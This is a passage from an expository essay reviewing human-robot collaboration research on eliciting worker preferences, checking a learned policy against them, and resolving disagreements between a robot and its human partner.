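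**Allowing "no preference".** In the delivery game, participants could answer "can't tell", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis. That is reasonable for training an algorithm, but a study of reliability should keep them, because they show where a mismatch doesn't matter. People may use the option to get through the questions faster, and repeating the questions also helps with this. If someone says she has no preference in a configuration, the researcher can ask her to pick an action anyway, and ask again later. If she picks the same action every time, she may have a preference.

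## What can be done when there are too many situations to ask about?

A job with ten parts, each of which can be unplaced, placed or finished, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. In 58,025 of them, at least one part is placed but not finished, so the robot has a decision to make. If a person needed ten seconds to answer for each of these, asking about all of them would take about 161 hours, or four working weeks. Asking only about the preferred path is quick, because someone who wants each part finished while she places the next one passes through 11 states before the job is complete. But she can leave that path in 45 ways by placing a single part out of order, and her 11 answers don't cover what the robot should do then.

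Nobody has a separate preference for each of 58,025 situations. Suppose she cares only about the order in which the robot finishes the parts. Ten parts have 3,628,800 possible orders, yet 22 well-chosen questions of the form "A before B?" are enough to identify hers. So few questions are enough because we assume that her preference is an order. If she cares instead about where her hand is when the drill starts, the 22 answers will still produce a complete policy, but it will be wrong. Every method for large tasks assumes some connection between answers in different states, and the methods differ mainly in the connection they assume.

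### Asking only when the answer is worth something

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, designed a robot that asks questions while it works. It offers the person two possible next actions, and the person picks one. The robot starts with a set of preferences the person might have and an estimate, learned beforehand, of each action's value under each one. It gives each preference a probability and updates the probabilities after every answer.

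The two-hole screw task shows how the robot decides whether to ask. The left screw is loose and the right hole is empty. Suppose there are two types of worker. With the first, waiting earns 7 points over the whole job and drilling now earns 4. With the second, the scores are reversed. If the robot assigns both types equal probability, either action earns 5.5 points on average. With a perfectly reliable answer, the robot would always choose the 7-point action, so the answer would be worth 1.5 points.

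People make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues assume that the person picks the first action with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two actions to her, and β describes how accurately she judges them. If β is 1, she picks the action that is 3 points better with probability 0.953. A robot that follows her answer can then expect 0.953 × 7 + 0.047 × 4 = 6.86 points, and the answer is worth 1.36. If the robot were already 90% sure that she belongs to the first type, it could expect 6.7 points without asking, and the answer would be worth only 0.16. A robot that asks when the answer is worth more than 1 point would ask in the first case and simply wait in the second.

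The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from this calculation. It takes the best action for each type before averaging over the types, which here gives 7 points both before and after the answer. Every question would be worth nothing under that formula. The paper's description in words matches the calculation above, and the experiments presumably used that version, since the robots did ask questions.

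In an online study, 22 people answered questions about whether a simulated car on a crowded highway should change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. Each person tried three methods for choosing when to ask. One used an estimate of the answer's value, one used high uncertainty about how good the car's best action was, and one picked moments at random.

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
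|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Asked at the important moments (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Drove the way I wanted (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The car that asked whenever it was unsure mostly repeated its questions. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, because an answer may leave the car just as unsure or make no difference to what it does. People's ratings were less decisive than they appear in the table, since only asking at the important moments was rated significantly better than the uncertainty method.

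This method needs somebody who can answer at once, which a person in heavy traffic may be unable to do. Myers and colleagues also expect people to find it hard to compare two small movements of a robot arm. They ran the method on a real arm that pushed a cup to a target, but a program that knew the target answered the questions.

The questions have another weakness when used as a check. The robot asks where it expects the answer to change its behaviour, so it has no reason to ask about a state in which it is confidently wrong. If it is wrongly certain that this worker wants it to wait, it will wait every time without asking. The share of these questions on which person and robot agree therefore doesn't measure similarity across the whole policy, and could be far too high or too low.

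### Choosing between whole runs

The robot can show two complete runs of the job instead of two actions and ask which is better. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studied this and related comparisons, including rankings of several runs. He used comparisons because people often can't demonstrate what they want very well, especially on a robot with many joints.

In a common version, the robot models the person as scoring each run on a few features, such as how long it takes and how close the drill comes to her hand. Each feature has a weight, and the robot estimates the weights that best explain her choices. It can then calculate a preferred action for every state, including the thousands that neither run passed through.

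However, one choice gives the robot very little information. If she prefers a run in which the robot starts with A and drills promptly to one in which it starts with C and waits, either difference could be the reason. To find out which, the robot needs another pair of runs that differ in only one respect. Bıyık therefore has the robot choose the comparison it expects to learn the most from. A choice between two runs can provide at most one bit of information, and only if both answers are equally likely. If the robot can already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the choice can provide at most 0.29 bits.

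Judging whole runs suits people who care about how the entire job goes, and it provides the strength of preference that the value-lost measure needs. But the person never names an action, so a computer calculates her "elicited policy" from her choices and a designer's list of features. If the list leaves out the noise of the drill and the noise bothers her, the calculated policy will be wrong, and more comparisons can't fix it.

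### What people learn from being asked

Suppose a robot arm has learned that a person wants it to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a run that carries the dishes low and stacks them with one that carries them high and leaves them unstacked. The person will reasonably conclude that the robot still hasn't learned that they want the dishes stacked.

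Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, use this example to argue that a robot's questions also tell people what it has learned. Their robot scores each possible question by

expected information gain + λ × b

where b measures how strongly the person would believe, after seeing the robot's recent questions, in a correct summary of what the robot has learned. The designer sets λ. At zero, the robot cares only about learning, and at very high values it cares only about informing the person. In between, it might show two runs that both stack the dishes, one low all the way and the other high at first.

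An online survey of 50 people confirmed that they could tell from such questions what a robot was unsure about. In a first study with a real robot, ten people found the combined questions easier to answer than purely informative ones and noticed no significant difference in how well the robot learned.

A second group of ten could stop the dish-stacking lesson whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, people were never confident and answered all twelve, while with the combined questions they stopped after about six. The groups were tiny, but answering about half as many questions is a large practical difference for anyone who must teach a robot before starting work.

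The combined questions have a drawback when the robot has learned something wrong. If it wrongly believes that the person wants the dishes stacked, both runs will stack them, and her choice will give it information only about height. She can see the mistake more easily than with the other kind of question, but none of the available answers lets her correct it. The participants could answer "I don't know", but not "both are wrong". Adding that second option would let the person report the mistake.

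### Asking for a plan

Comparisons are good for finding out what somebody wants. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, use questions to find out how somebody thinks a robot works. In their example, a company replaces a robot with a new model that, unlike the old one, has to crouch and tuck in its arm before moving, or it can topple over. Its human teammate may have heard about both requirements, either one alone, or neither, so the robot has four possibilities to consider.

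The robot first describes a situation and a goal, namely that it is in room A and has to reach room B. It asks the teammate for a plan and looks up the answer:

| What the teammate believes the robot needs before moving | Plan the teammate would give |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Move |
| To crouch | Crouch, move |
| To tuck in its arm | Tuck, move |
| Both | Crouch, tuck, move |

A single answer identifies one of the four models if each action does only one thing. But in the paper's definition, tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch, so someone who knows both restrictions could give the same answer, "tuck, move", as someone who knows only about the arm.

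To avoid this, the robot can test one belief at a time and separate the four models with two yes-or-no questions. It first tells the teammate that it is in room A and already crouching, and asks whether simply moving to room B would work. A "no" can only mean that the teammate thinks the robot must also tuck in its arm. It then asks the same question about a robot whose arm is tucked in but which isn't crouching. A "no" here means that the teammate knows the robot must crouch.

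With n uncertain conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible models, but at most n questions are needed. Ten conditions give 1,024 models, and in one benchmark problem of that size, Grover and colleagues' program needed 9.4 questions on average, because it could sometimes combine two. Writing the questions took half a minute, and a robot could do this in advance.

These tests of a program involved no human teammates. The method assumes that the person's real beliefs are among the candidates. When it asks for a plan, it also assumes that people give the shortest one that works. Someone who always tucks in the arm out of habit would therefore appear to believe that tucking is required. The yes-or-no questions are less prone to this error, but they also fail if the teammate imagines an obstacle that isn't on the robot's list.

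The method can't replace questions about preferences, but it can show what a preference depends on. A worker may say that Abbie should wait because she believes the robot can't drill safely while she is placing the next screw. The elicitation tool would record only "wait". If she is wrong about the drill, she might change her answer once she finds out.

### Asking for reasons

A reason can cover far more states than a single choice can. "Don't drill next to my hand" applies to thousands of states in the ten-part job, including many the worker has never imagined. To turn the sentence into a policy, somebody has to decide how close counts as "next to" and what the robot should do instead.

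For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected reasons for individual actions from pairs of people working together. ALMANAC is a dataset for training and testing language models, and no robot took part. In each of the 25 pairs, the Guide had a map with a marked route. The Follower had a map with only the landmarks and had to draw the route from the Guide's text messages.

When the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, the computer asked both people to say briefly what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and why they themselves were acting as they were. After the task, each person reviewed their own actions. For each action, they explained their reason aloud and answered four multiple-choice questions about the team's goal, their partner's understanding, what had prompted the action, and whether the two shared the same understanding. The 50 participants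 annotated 2,987 actions, or about 60 each, so each person answered roughly 240 multiple-choice questions. Collecting these reasons takes more effort per action than the screw-task tool did, so it saves time only if the reasons also apply to new states.

People who explain their actions afterwards may be reconstructing their reasons. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing what participants said during the task with what they said later. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, people's remarks were closer to their own later explanations (0.43) than to those of other participants at the same stage (0.33). However, the software showed people the nearest of their earlier remarks while they were explaining each action, which weakens this evidence. They may have been consistent because they had just reread those remarks.

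The researchers then tested whether language models could work out the reasons without asking. The models received the session history, a profile of the participant and the participant's earlier annotations, and had to predict the next annotations. Four general-purpose models correctly predicted what drove the Follower's next action 52% to 60% of the time, but only 23% to 32% of the time for the Guide. A small model the researchers trained on part of the dataset did better for Followers, at 65% to 70%, but no better for Guides.

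These results are poor for the Guides. In the test sessions, people chose "executing an agreed plan" for about 42% of actions on average, so a program that always gave that answer might have beaten every model. This comparison is rough because the 42% covers both roles, and Guides may have chosen that answer less often. The test set also had only six sessions.

Knowing the reasons didn't help much in predicting actions, either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly predicted what type of action the Follower would take next 56% of the time when the Guide could see the drawing and 59% when the Guide couldn't. With the participants' own annotations, these figures rose to 58% and 61%. Perhaps the models use the reasons poorly, or a label such as "confirming with my partner" is too vague to help much in predicting the next move. A robot needs a more specific reason, like "I'm waiting because the drill is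 too close".

A language model could also interview the worker instead of guessing her preferences. It could ask her why she wants Abbie to wait, turn her answer into a rule, and then show her a few states in which the rule decides what Abbie does. The last step is essential because she may agree with "don't drill next to my hand" but object when she sees that the model's rule makes Abbie stop whenever she reaches for the tray. ALMANAC doesn't test this kind of interview, but its results are a good reason not to let the model answer for her.

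### Working it out from what people do

The robot can also infer the person's preference from her behaviour instead of asking. Nikolaidis did this in his thesis after he found that the learned policies worked badly when people changed their behaviour. An ordinary policy depends only on the state of the bench, so it prescribes the same action for two people who have reached the same state for different reasons. In his new framework, the person's preference is a hidden variable, and the robot chooses its actions using the bench's visible state and its estimate of that preference. It learns the possible preferences from demonstrations in which two partners do the job together.

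Each time the person acts, the robot multiplies the probability of each preference by the chance that someone with that preference would take that action. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of worker equally likely. One likes to place all the screws before any drilling, and the other wants each screw drilled first. The first screw is in, and the robot is waiting. At this point, the first kind of worker places another screw with probability 0.9 and the second kind with probability 0.3. If she places one, the probability that she is the first kind rises from 0.5 to

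(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and if she goes on to place the third screw in the same way, it rises to 0.9. Should she later start pausing after each screw, the probability will fall again and the robot will change what it does without any new training.

Nikolaidis compared this method with earlier ones using data from the place-and-drill trials, and it kept working as people's behaviour deviated further from what the robot had learned. However, the robot can only recognise preferences on its list. If a person works in a style that none of the demonstrations contained, the robot will treat them as whichever listed type they most resemble.

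People's behaviour can also show what they believe about a robot. The robot's estimate of those beliefs is called a second-order mental model. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a robot could ask people what they believe, but that this is intrusive and possibly inefficient. In their example, people walk past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is sure the arm will stay over the box may pass close to it, while someone who thinks it might swing round will keep well away.

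They tested the idea with 102 people online, who moved a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the player. Before each set of five trials, participants learned which of these it would do, practised, and had to predict its next move correctly. The researchers therefore knew what each person believed about the robot and could check whether the person's route revealed that belief.

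They assumed that people mostly choose moves that serve their goal well, given how they expect the robot to behave. Their program then calculated which of the four beliefs made the observed route most likely. The routes did contain information about people's beliefs, but Brooks and Szafir warn that the inference can be noisy. Choosing among four known, correct beliefs is also easier than discovering a new worker's mistaken belief. Even a perfect inference would show only what people expect the robot to do, not what they want it to do.

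### Why inferred preferences can't check the robot

Inferred preferences are available for all 59,049 states, but a similarity score that uses them in place of the person's answers can be high even when the robot has learned the wrong policy. Subject 5, for example, placed all the screws himself only because Abbie didn't drill promptly. If a robot ignored his first pause, the calculation above, applied to his next two placements, would give a 90% probability that he liked working that way, and the robot would learn to wait. A researcher who inferred his preference from the same run would also get "wait", so the two policies would match perfectly even though Subject 5 was still annoyed.

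The match shows only that the robot and the researcher drew the same conclusion from the same behaviour. Checking with a different algorithm might reveal a mistake in the calculation, but both algorithms would have learned from a run in which he did something he didn't want to do. New runs might not help either, because he would probably give up again if Abbie still waited.

Answers to questions have the same limitation once a robot has learned from them. An independent check needs answers that the robot never used.

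Checking a policy takes far fewer answers than specifying one. If a researcher picks 100 states at random and the robot's action matches the preferred action in 80 of them, the share of matches across all states is probably between 72% and 88%. That range is practically the same whether the job has a thousand states or a million. At ten seconds each, the 100 questions take about 17 minutes.

It is better to draw the states from many recorded runs than from the full list of 59,049. About nine out of ten states on that list contain at least two placed but unfinished parts, which hardly ever happens if the robot finishes each part promptly. The runs should include some with other people and some with a robot that behaves differently, so that the sample isn't limited to the situations this robot creates. A fault that affects 1% of the states would still escape a sample of 100 more than a third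 of the time, so the researcher should also add any state in which the wrong action could injure someone.

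## What does a disagreement mean, and who should change?

Take a single mismatch in the screw task. Screw A is loose, holes B and C are empty, and the worker says she wants Abbie to drill A, but Abbie's learned policy is to wait. The similarity score counts the mismatch without explaining it, and the right response depends on the cause. There are at least five possibilities:

| Possible cause | What would distinguish it |
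|---|---|
| The robot learned wrongly | She drilled A in this state whenever she had the drill, or the training never reached this state, and she gives the same answer every time |
| She misreported what she wants | She says "wait" when someone repeats or rewords the question, and keeps saying it |
| She changed her mind | She wanted Abbie to wait during training, now consistently wants it to drill, and can say what changed |
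| Both actions suit her | She says she wouldn't mind if Abbie waited |
| She misunderstands the task or the robot | Her reason for drilling is false, and her answer changes once she learns the facts |

It makes sense to start by asking the participant "Would you mind if it waited?", because the question takes a few seconds and a "no" settles the disagreement. A misunderstanding is the hardest cause to confirm, since she may say "wait" just to be agreeable after being told she is wrong. A researcher can check by asking about another state that the same fact covers. If she now understands why Abbie shouldn't drill A early, she should also want Abbie to wait when only B is loose.

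The most likely cause of a disagreement depends on how the robot was trained. By the earlier estimate, the robot disagreed with people on 2 of 57 drilling actions after cross-training and 13 of 51 after training by ratings. If people misreport their preferred action 3% of the time, each group would contain one or two misreports. Misreports could therefore explain nearly all the disagreements after cross-training, but only about one in eight of those after training by ratings.

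### Retraining the robot

The simplest response is for the robot to adopt her answer. In cross-training, this means treating the answer as one more demonstration. In the ordinary screw task, where the order doesn't affect the finished part, this is nearly always right, because she is the one who has to work beside the drill. If she misreported her preference, she loses a few seconds and can correct the robot in the next round.

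Suppose the panel shifts slightly if Abbie drills before all three screws are in, so that the last hole no longer lines up. A worker who doesn't know this may ask Abbie to drill right away. If Abbie retrains on the worker's answers, it will match them perfectly but spoil every panel.

People can also form a preference from a small hint. In the table-carrying experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted participants to prefer the arrangement that was worse for the robot HERB's sensor, so they told participants that the table started slightly rotated towards it, which made that arrangement look closer. A robot that learned the resulting preference would mostly have learned the effect of the hint.

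Abbie could try the worker's way for one run before being retrained permanently, and someone could then ask the worker again. This would help if she had never seen Abbie drill promptly and was only imagining how it would feel, but not if the damage showed up later, when another worker tried to fit the panel.

### Explaining what the person has missed

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite assumption, that the robot already has the correct reward function. Their method, Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), treats a person's poor choices as evidence that she doesn't know part of that function.

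In the shifting panel example, suppose the reward is 3 points for the time that prompt drilling saves and −10 points for a panel that doesn't line up. The worker may know about both, only the time, only the alignment, or neither. The robot works out the best policy for each of these four cases and compares each policy with what she does. If she has the drill and uses it on A at once, the most likely explanation is that she knows about the time but not the alignment.

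The robot then simulates the rest of the job under her policy and scores it with the full reward, which gives 3 − 10 = −7. It repeats the simulation with one missing part added. When alignment is added, the policy is to wait, which scores 0, so telling her about the alignment raises the score by 7 points. If several parts were missing, the robot would mention only the one that raised the score most.

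Speaking is one of the actions the robot can choose, so it weighs this gain against the downside of interrupting her. If it decides to speak, it fills in a template with her action, the failure it will lead to and the reason. Here it might say, "If you drill A now, the last hole won't line up, because the panel shifts."

The formula Tabrez and colleagues propose for comparing the explanations produces oddly cautious probabilities. It gives each candidate reward function a score of e^L, where L is the likelihood of the person's actions under that function, and divides by the sum of the scores. Since L is between 0 and 1, the scores can't differ much. Even if the person's actions were certain under one of two candidates and impossible under the other, the first would get only 73%. Bayes' rule would give it 100% if both were equally likely at the start. Longer sequences make this worse, because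 the likelihood of any exact sequence usually shrinks with each step and the scores become nearly equal. Using the logarithm of L in the exponent would fix this.

To test RARE, the researchers had 26 people from a university play a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm called Sawyer. The person and Sawyer filled opposite sides of a six-by-six board with coloured blocks at the same time. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. After choosing a block, the person had to solve a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave Sawyer time to interrupt.

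When a player was about to make the puzzle unsolvable, Sawyer told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and told the other group which rule they would end up breaking as well. Players failed in 8 of 10 games without the reason and in 2 of 10 with it. Tabrez and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 on Fisher's exact test, calculated from these counts). People who didn't get a reason often didn't believe the warning, and one wrote that Sawyer "did not give details regarding the wrong step". Of the two people who failed despite getting a reason, one hadn't taken in the warning and the other had started to treat Sawyer as a competitor.

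The study is good evidence that giving reasons helps, but weaker evidence for RARE's account of why people go wrong. RARE assumes that people plan well but don't know the whole reward. These players had learned both rules and solved short test puzzles before the game, so they probably went wrong by not looking far enough ahead. Sawyer's explanations seem to have helped anyway, perhaps because they pointed out a consequence the players had missed.

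RARE also looks only for missing knowledge. It can't correct a worker who wrongly believes that Abbie's drill overheats unless it rests between screws. And because it needs a policy for every combination of known parts, ten parts would require 1,024 policies.

A bigger problem arises when the disagreement is about preferences. Suppose a worker wants the drilling done promptly because waiting bores her, but the reward doesn't include boredom. RARE can't represent her reason, so it will look for something she doesn't know and explain that instead.

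### Showing the person what the robot will do

A robot can also help a person predict its actions without trying to change what she wants. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a program called AI Teacher for this purpose. They measured a person's knowledge as the share of states in which she correctly predicts the robot's action. This measure is much like the similarity score, but it uses the actions she expects instead of the ones she prefers.

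AI Teacher starts with a list of policies that the person might think the robot follows, and gives each a probability. After showing her an example of the robot's behaviour, it raises the probability of the policies that fit it and lowers the others. It searches possible sequences of examples for one that should improve her predictions most.

Suppose she thinks Abbie might drill at once, wait for two screws or wait for all three, but Abbie's actual policy is to wait for all three. She would learn nothing from an example with an empty bench, because Abbie waits there under all three policies. If she sees Abbie wait with only A in place, she can rule out immediate drilling. If she sees it wait with both A and B in place, she can rule out both wrong policies, so AI Teacher would choose that example.

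People can also set up a situation themselves and ask what the robot would do. In a study with 24 people and three simulated robots, Qian and Unhelkar compared learning from examples chosen by a program, examples chosen by the person, and a mixture of the two. Everyone got 25 examples per robot and then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

People were right 75% of the time on average. The three ways of learning did not differ significantly in how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or understood the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). The biggest gap was for a recycling robot, where people scored 90% with a mixture of their own and the program's examples and 68% with the program's examples alone, but only eight people used each method with that robot. The program-only condition also used an older algorithm to choose its examples, so the gap may not be due to interactivity. People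 rated the ways of learning differently (p = 0.049), and 92% thought choosing their own examples was important.

The robot that people found hardest to understand had by far the fewest states, 400 compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. It sometimes drove backwards, which people didn't expect. A policy that covers many states can therefore be easy to predict if it fits what people already assume.

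This kind of teaching helps with the mismatch over screw A if the worker asked for drilling because she misunderstood how Abbie works, but not if she just dislikes the waiting.

### A robot that pushes back and sometimes gives in

In the table-carrying experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot estimate how willing each person was to adapt. They call this willingness α, the probability that a person who has seen the robot try a different strategy will switch to it at the next step.

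The robot, HERB, starts with five equally likely values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for α, the chance that a partner will follow its lead. For a new partner, that chance therefore averages 50%. If she has seen HERB turn the table the other way and sticks to her own direction, HERB multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. The chance that she will follow next time drops to 25%, and if she refuses again, it drops to 17%. (These figures ignore a small allowance for random moves.) Eventually the expected loss from holding out exceeds what HERB could gain from its own arrangement, so it switches to her direction.

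An early version stored only one previous step, which caused a problem in 23% of the runs in a pilot study with 30 people. The person and HERB switched at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When the person switched back, HERB treated this as evidence that the person was adapting. Storing three steps solved the problem in this task.

Participants took up HERB's strategy more often than cross-trained people did. They also gave HERB higher trustworthiness ratings than a group whose robot never gave in (p = 0.048), though they weren't significantly more satisfied than that group. Their trustworthiness ratings were at most slightly lower than those after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

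In the follow-up experiments, however, most people who hadn't adapted to HERB at first still didn't adapt later. In one, 43 people carried the table again after HERB had reset its estimate of them. Those who had got their way the first time trusted HERB more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched to its strategy. In another, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who hadn't adapted to it with the table, 79% didn't adapt in the hallway either. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

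When a robot gives in, people therefore learn to expect it to do so again. This makes the robot more predictable but less able to persuade them later, even when it has a good reason.

HERB also never explained what was wrong with the other arrangement. It just turned the table the other way, and people had to guess why. In the repeated experiment, the people most likely to adapt were those who trusted HERB more at the start and were less confident in their own ability. An unsure worker would presumably follow a robot just as readily when it was wrong.

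### Letting either side be wrong

RARE assumes the robot is right, and learning from demonstrations assumes the person is. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that assumes neither. The robot keeps one list of facts it believes and another of facts it thinks the person believes. If the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect, the robot and the person talk.

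In the shifting panel example, Abbie might say to the worker, "I expected you to wait, but you drilled A. Can you explain?" If the worker answers that she wanted to save time, a language model decides whether Abbie's list or the worker's is missing a fact. It might add "she cares about time" to Abbie's list and "the panel shifts" to the worker's. Abbie would then change its plan, or tell her about the panel and ask her to repeat that fact in her own words.

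This seems a sensible way to deal with a mismatch whose cause is unknown, but it is only a proposal. Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot would prepare a dinner party, but they report no results. They plan to give both sides correct but incomplete information, so the experiment would not cover false beliefs, or two people who know all the facts and still want different things.

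Another gap is that their definition of success doesn't require the person to accept the plan. The conversation is complete when the robot and the person each predict the other's policy closely. A worker who correctly expects Abbie to wait, and hates it, would meet that condition. The method does list preferences among the facts to exchange, so an implementation could add that requirement.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also uses a language model, to predict how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's. It argues that we can't expect people to describe everything they believe to a robot that assists them at home, and that they may not even realise the robot doesn't know about some object. That is a fair objection to long questionnaires, but the language model's prediction is only a guess, so the robot should check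 it with the person before acting on it.

### Going over it afterwards, or interrupting in time

People who are busy with a task may not want to discuss a disagreement right away. Military and medical teams often hold an after-action review, in which they watch recordings of what they did and work out what went wrong. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, developed a version for a person and an AI agent building a house together in the video game Minecraft.

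Their tool plays video of both players' views side by side and marks where the agent made decisions. The person can pause the video and ask a language model questions. The model is given a log of the events and a description of how the agent works, but not the video. For instance, someone might notice that the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough, and ask which stage of its plan it was in.

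Military reviewers typically classify a mistake as one of perception, decision or execution, which would also be useful for Abbie. If Abbie fails to drill A during the job, its policy may be to wait, its sensors may have missed the screw, or the drill may have jammed. Retraining would fix only a faulty policy.

Gu and colleagues outline a user study but report no results, so there is no evidence yet that their tool helps people and agents work together. They also cite earlier work in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately. After such a review, a worker could be confident but wrong about why Abbie waited.

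In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a program of the same name that watches two teammates, estimates what each is trying to do and interrupts them during the task if their plans don't fit together.

The researchers simulated two tasks in which a person and a robot worked as teammates. The teammates couldn't talk and saw only part of the scene. In one task, they had to rescue seven flood victims. In the other, they had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and each box needed both of them. The order of the boxes didn't matter as long as both teammates went for the same one. Two actions can therefore be equally good in themselves and still cause problems if the teammates choose differently.

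To train Socratic, 40 people played each task four times and marked where they were heading. After each game, they watched a replay and corrected any destination they had marked wrongly. The same step would suit the screw task, because people could correct a misreport before anyone retrained the robot.

During a game, Socratic infers where both teammates are heading from their movements. It then compares their expected score with the expected score under the best joint plan. If the difference is large enough, it pauses the game and recommends that plan. In the box task, the difference had to exceed six time steps, one for the interruption and five as a safety margin.

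In a randomised trial with 30 people per group, the group with Socratic scored 90.8 in the box task and the group without it scored 78.6. Each point is one time step saved, and the scores include a one-point deduction for every interruption. In the flood task, the group with Socratic rescued 6.1 victims on average and the other group rescued 5.3. Socratic interrupted 3.9 times on average in the box task and 2.3 times in the flood task. People rated it 3.81 out of 5 on average in the box task and 3.28 in the flood task, where more of them disagreed than agreed that its suggestions came in time.

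The reported p-values (below 0.001 for the boxes and 0.01 for the flood) are consistent with a test that treated all 90 games in each group as independent, although each person played three. If the test did this, the evidence is weaker than it looks, especially for the flood task.

It is also unclear why Socratic helped. Socratic could see the whole scene, while the players saw only part of it. Telling players where their teammate was might have worked just as well, without estimating anyone's intentions. A third group that was told only the teammate's location would have settled the question.

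### Who should have the last word?

One argument for deferring to the worker is that she knows what she likes and has to live with the result. A robot that does what she asked is also easy to predict, which matters when her fingers are near a drill. HERB's behaviour depended on a hidden estimate of her willingness to adapt, so she couldn't tell when it would switch to her preference. And if a robot follows her instructions and she turns out to be wrong, it is clear who made the decision.

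The argument for correcting her is that she may not know the consequences of her preference. In the Sudoku study, a robot that went along with people's moves would have let them make the puzzle unsolvable. On a factory floor, a mistake could crack a panel or injure a hand. Few people would want a colleague to stay silent in that situation, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a robot.

However, correcting people also changes the standard by which researchers judge the robot. Suppose Abbie matches one of a worker's three answers, then persuades her that waiting is better. She changes her other two answers, and the similarity rises from 1/3 to 1, although Abbie has learned nothing. The worker is better off if Abbie was right about the panel, but the score rises just as much if it was wrong.

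Nikolaidis and colleagues have some evidence that this could easily happen. In a separate experiment with only the hallway task, they asked 65 people which side they preferred to walk on, then made that side HERB's goal. HERB had no better claim to it, yet 48% of the people moved to the other side. Some may have moved out of politeness and still preferred their original side. But a researcher who looked only at where people ended up would have concluded that nearly half of them agreed with HERB, even though all of them had initially wanted the side HERB was heading for.

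Defenders of correction can reply that a deferential robot influences people too. Subject 5 in the screw task gave up on prompt drilling because Abbie kept waiting, even though nobody had designed Abbie to persuade him. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a worker benefits from learning that the panel shifts. But getting her to change by wearing her down or by claiming something she can't check seems objectionable.

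A workable rule would depend on what the disagreement is about. If it is only about taste, the robot should do as she asks. If her way is slower, the robot can tell her how much slower and let her choose. If her way could injure someone or ruin the part, the robot should refuse, explain why and say what it will do instead. An engineer should set those limits in advance and tell her about them, so that a refusal doesn't surprise her. The robot's reward function alone isn't enough to justify a refusal, because an error in it may have caused the disagreement.

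Researchers can also protect the standard they use to judge the robot by keeping the answers people gave before any correction. They can then report the robot's scores against both the original and the revised answers, with the reason for each revision. If only the score against the revised answers rises, the improvement came from people changing their answers rather than from a change in the robot's policy.

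Someone also has to decide whose answers count. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied office and research teams that used AI agents. In one scientific team, three people gave three different answers to the same question from an agent. In the researchers' own shared workspace, people's thinking often changed while the written goals stayed the same, and the agents kept consulting the old goals. The researchers argue that a team needs to know who has the authority to make or confirm a decision, and whether a recorded goal is still current. They present their cases as illustrations and haven't tested the framework they draw from them, but both problems could easily arise with a robot. If two workers share Abbie, and one wants prompt drilling while the other wants the drill still until her hands are clear, retraining after each complaint would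 make Abbie follow whoever complained last. Abbie needs a separate policy for each worker, dated so that somebody knows when to ask again.
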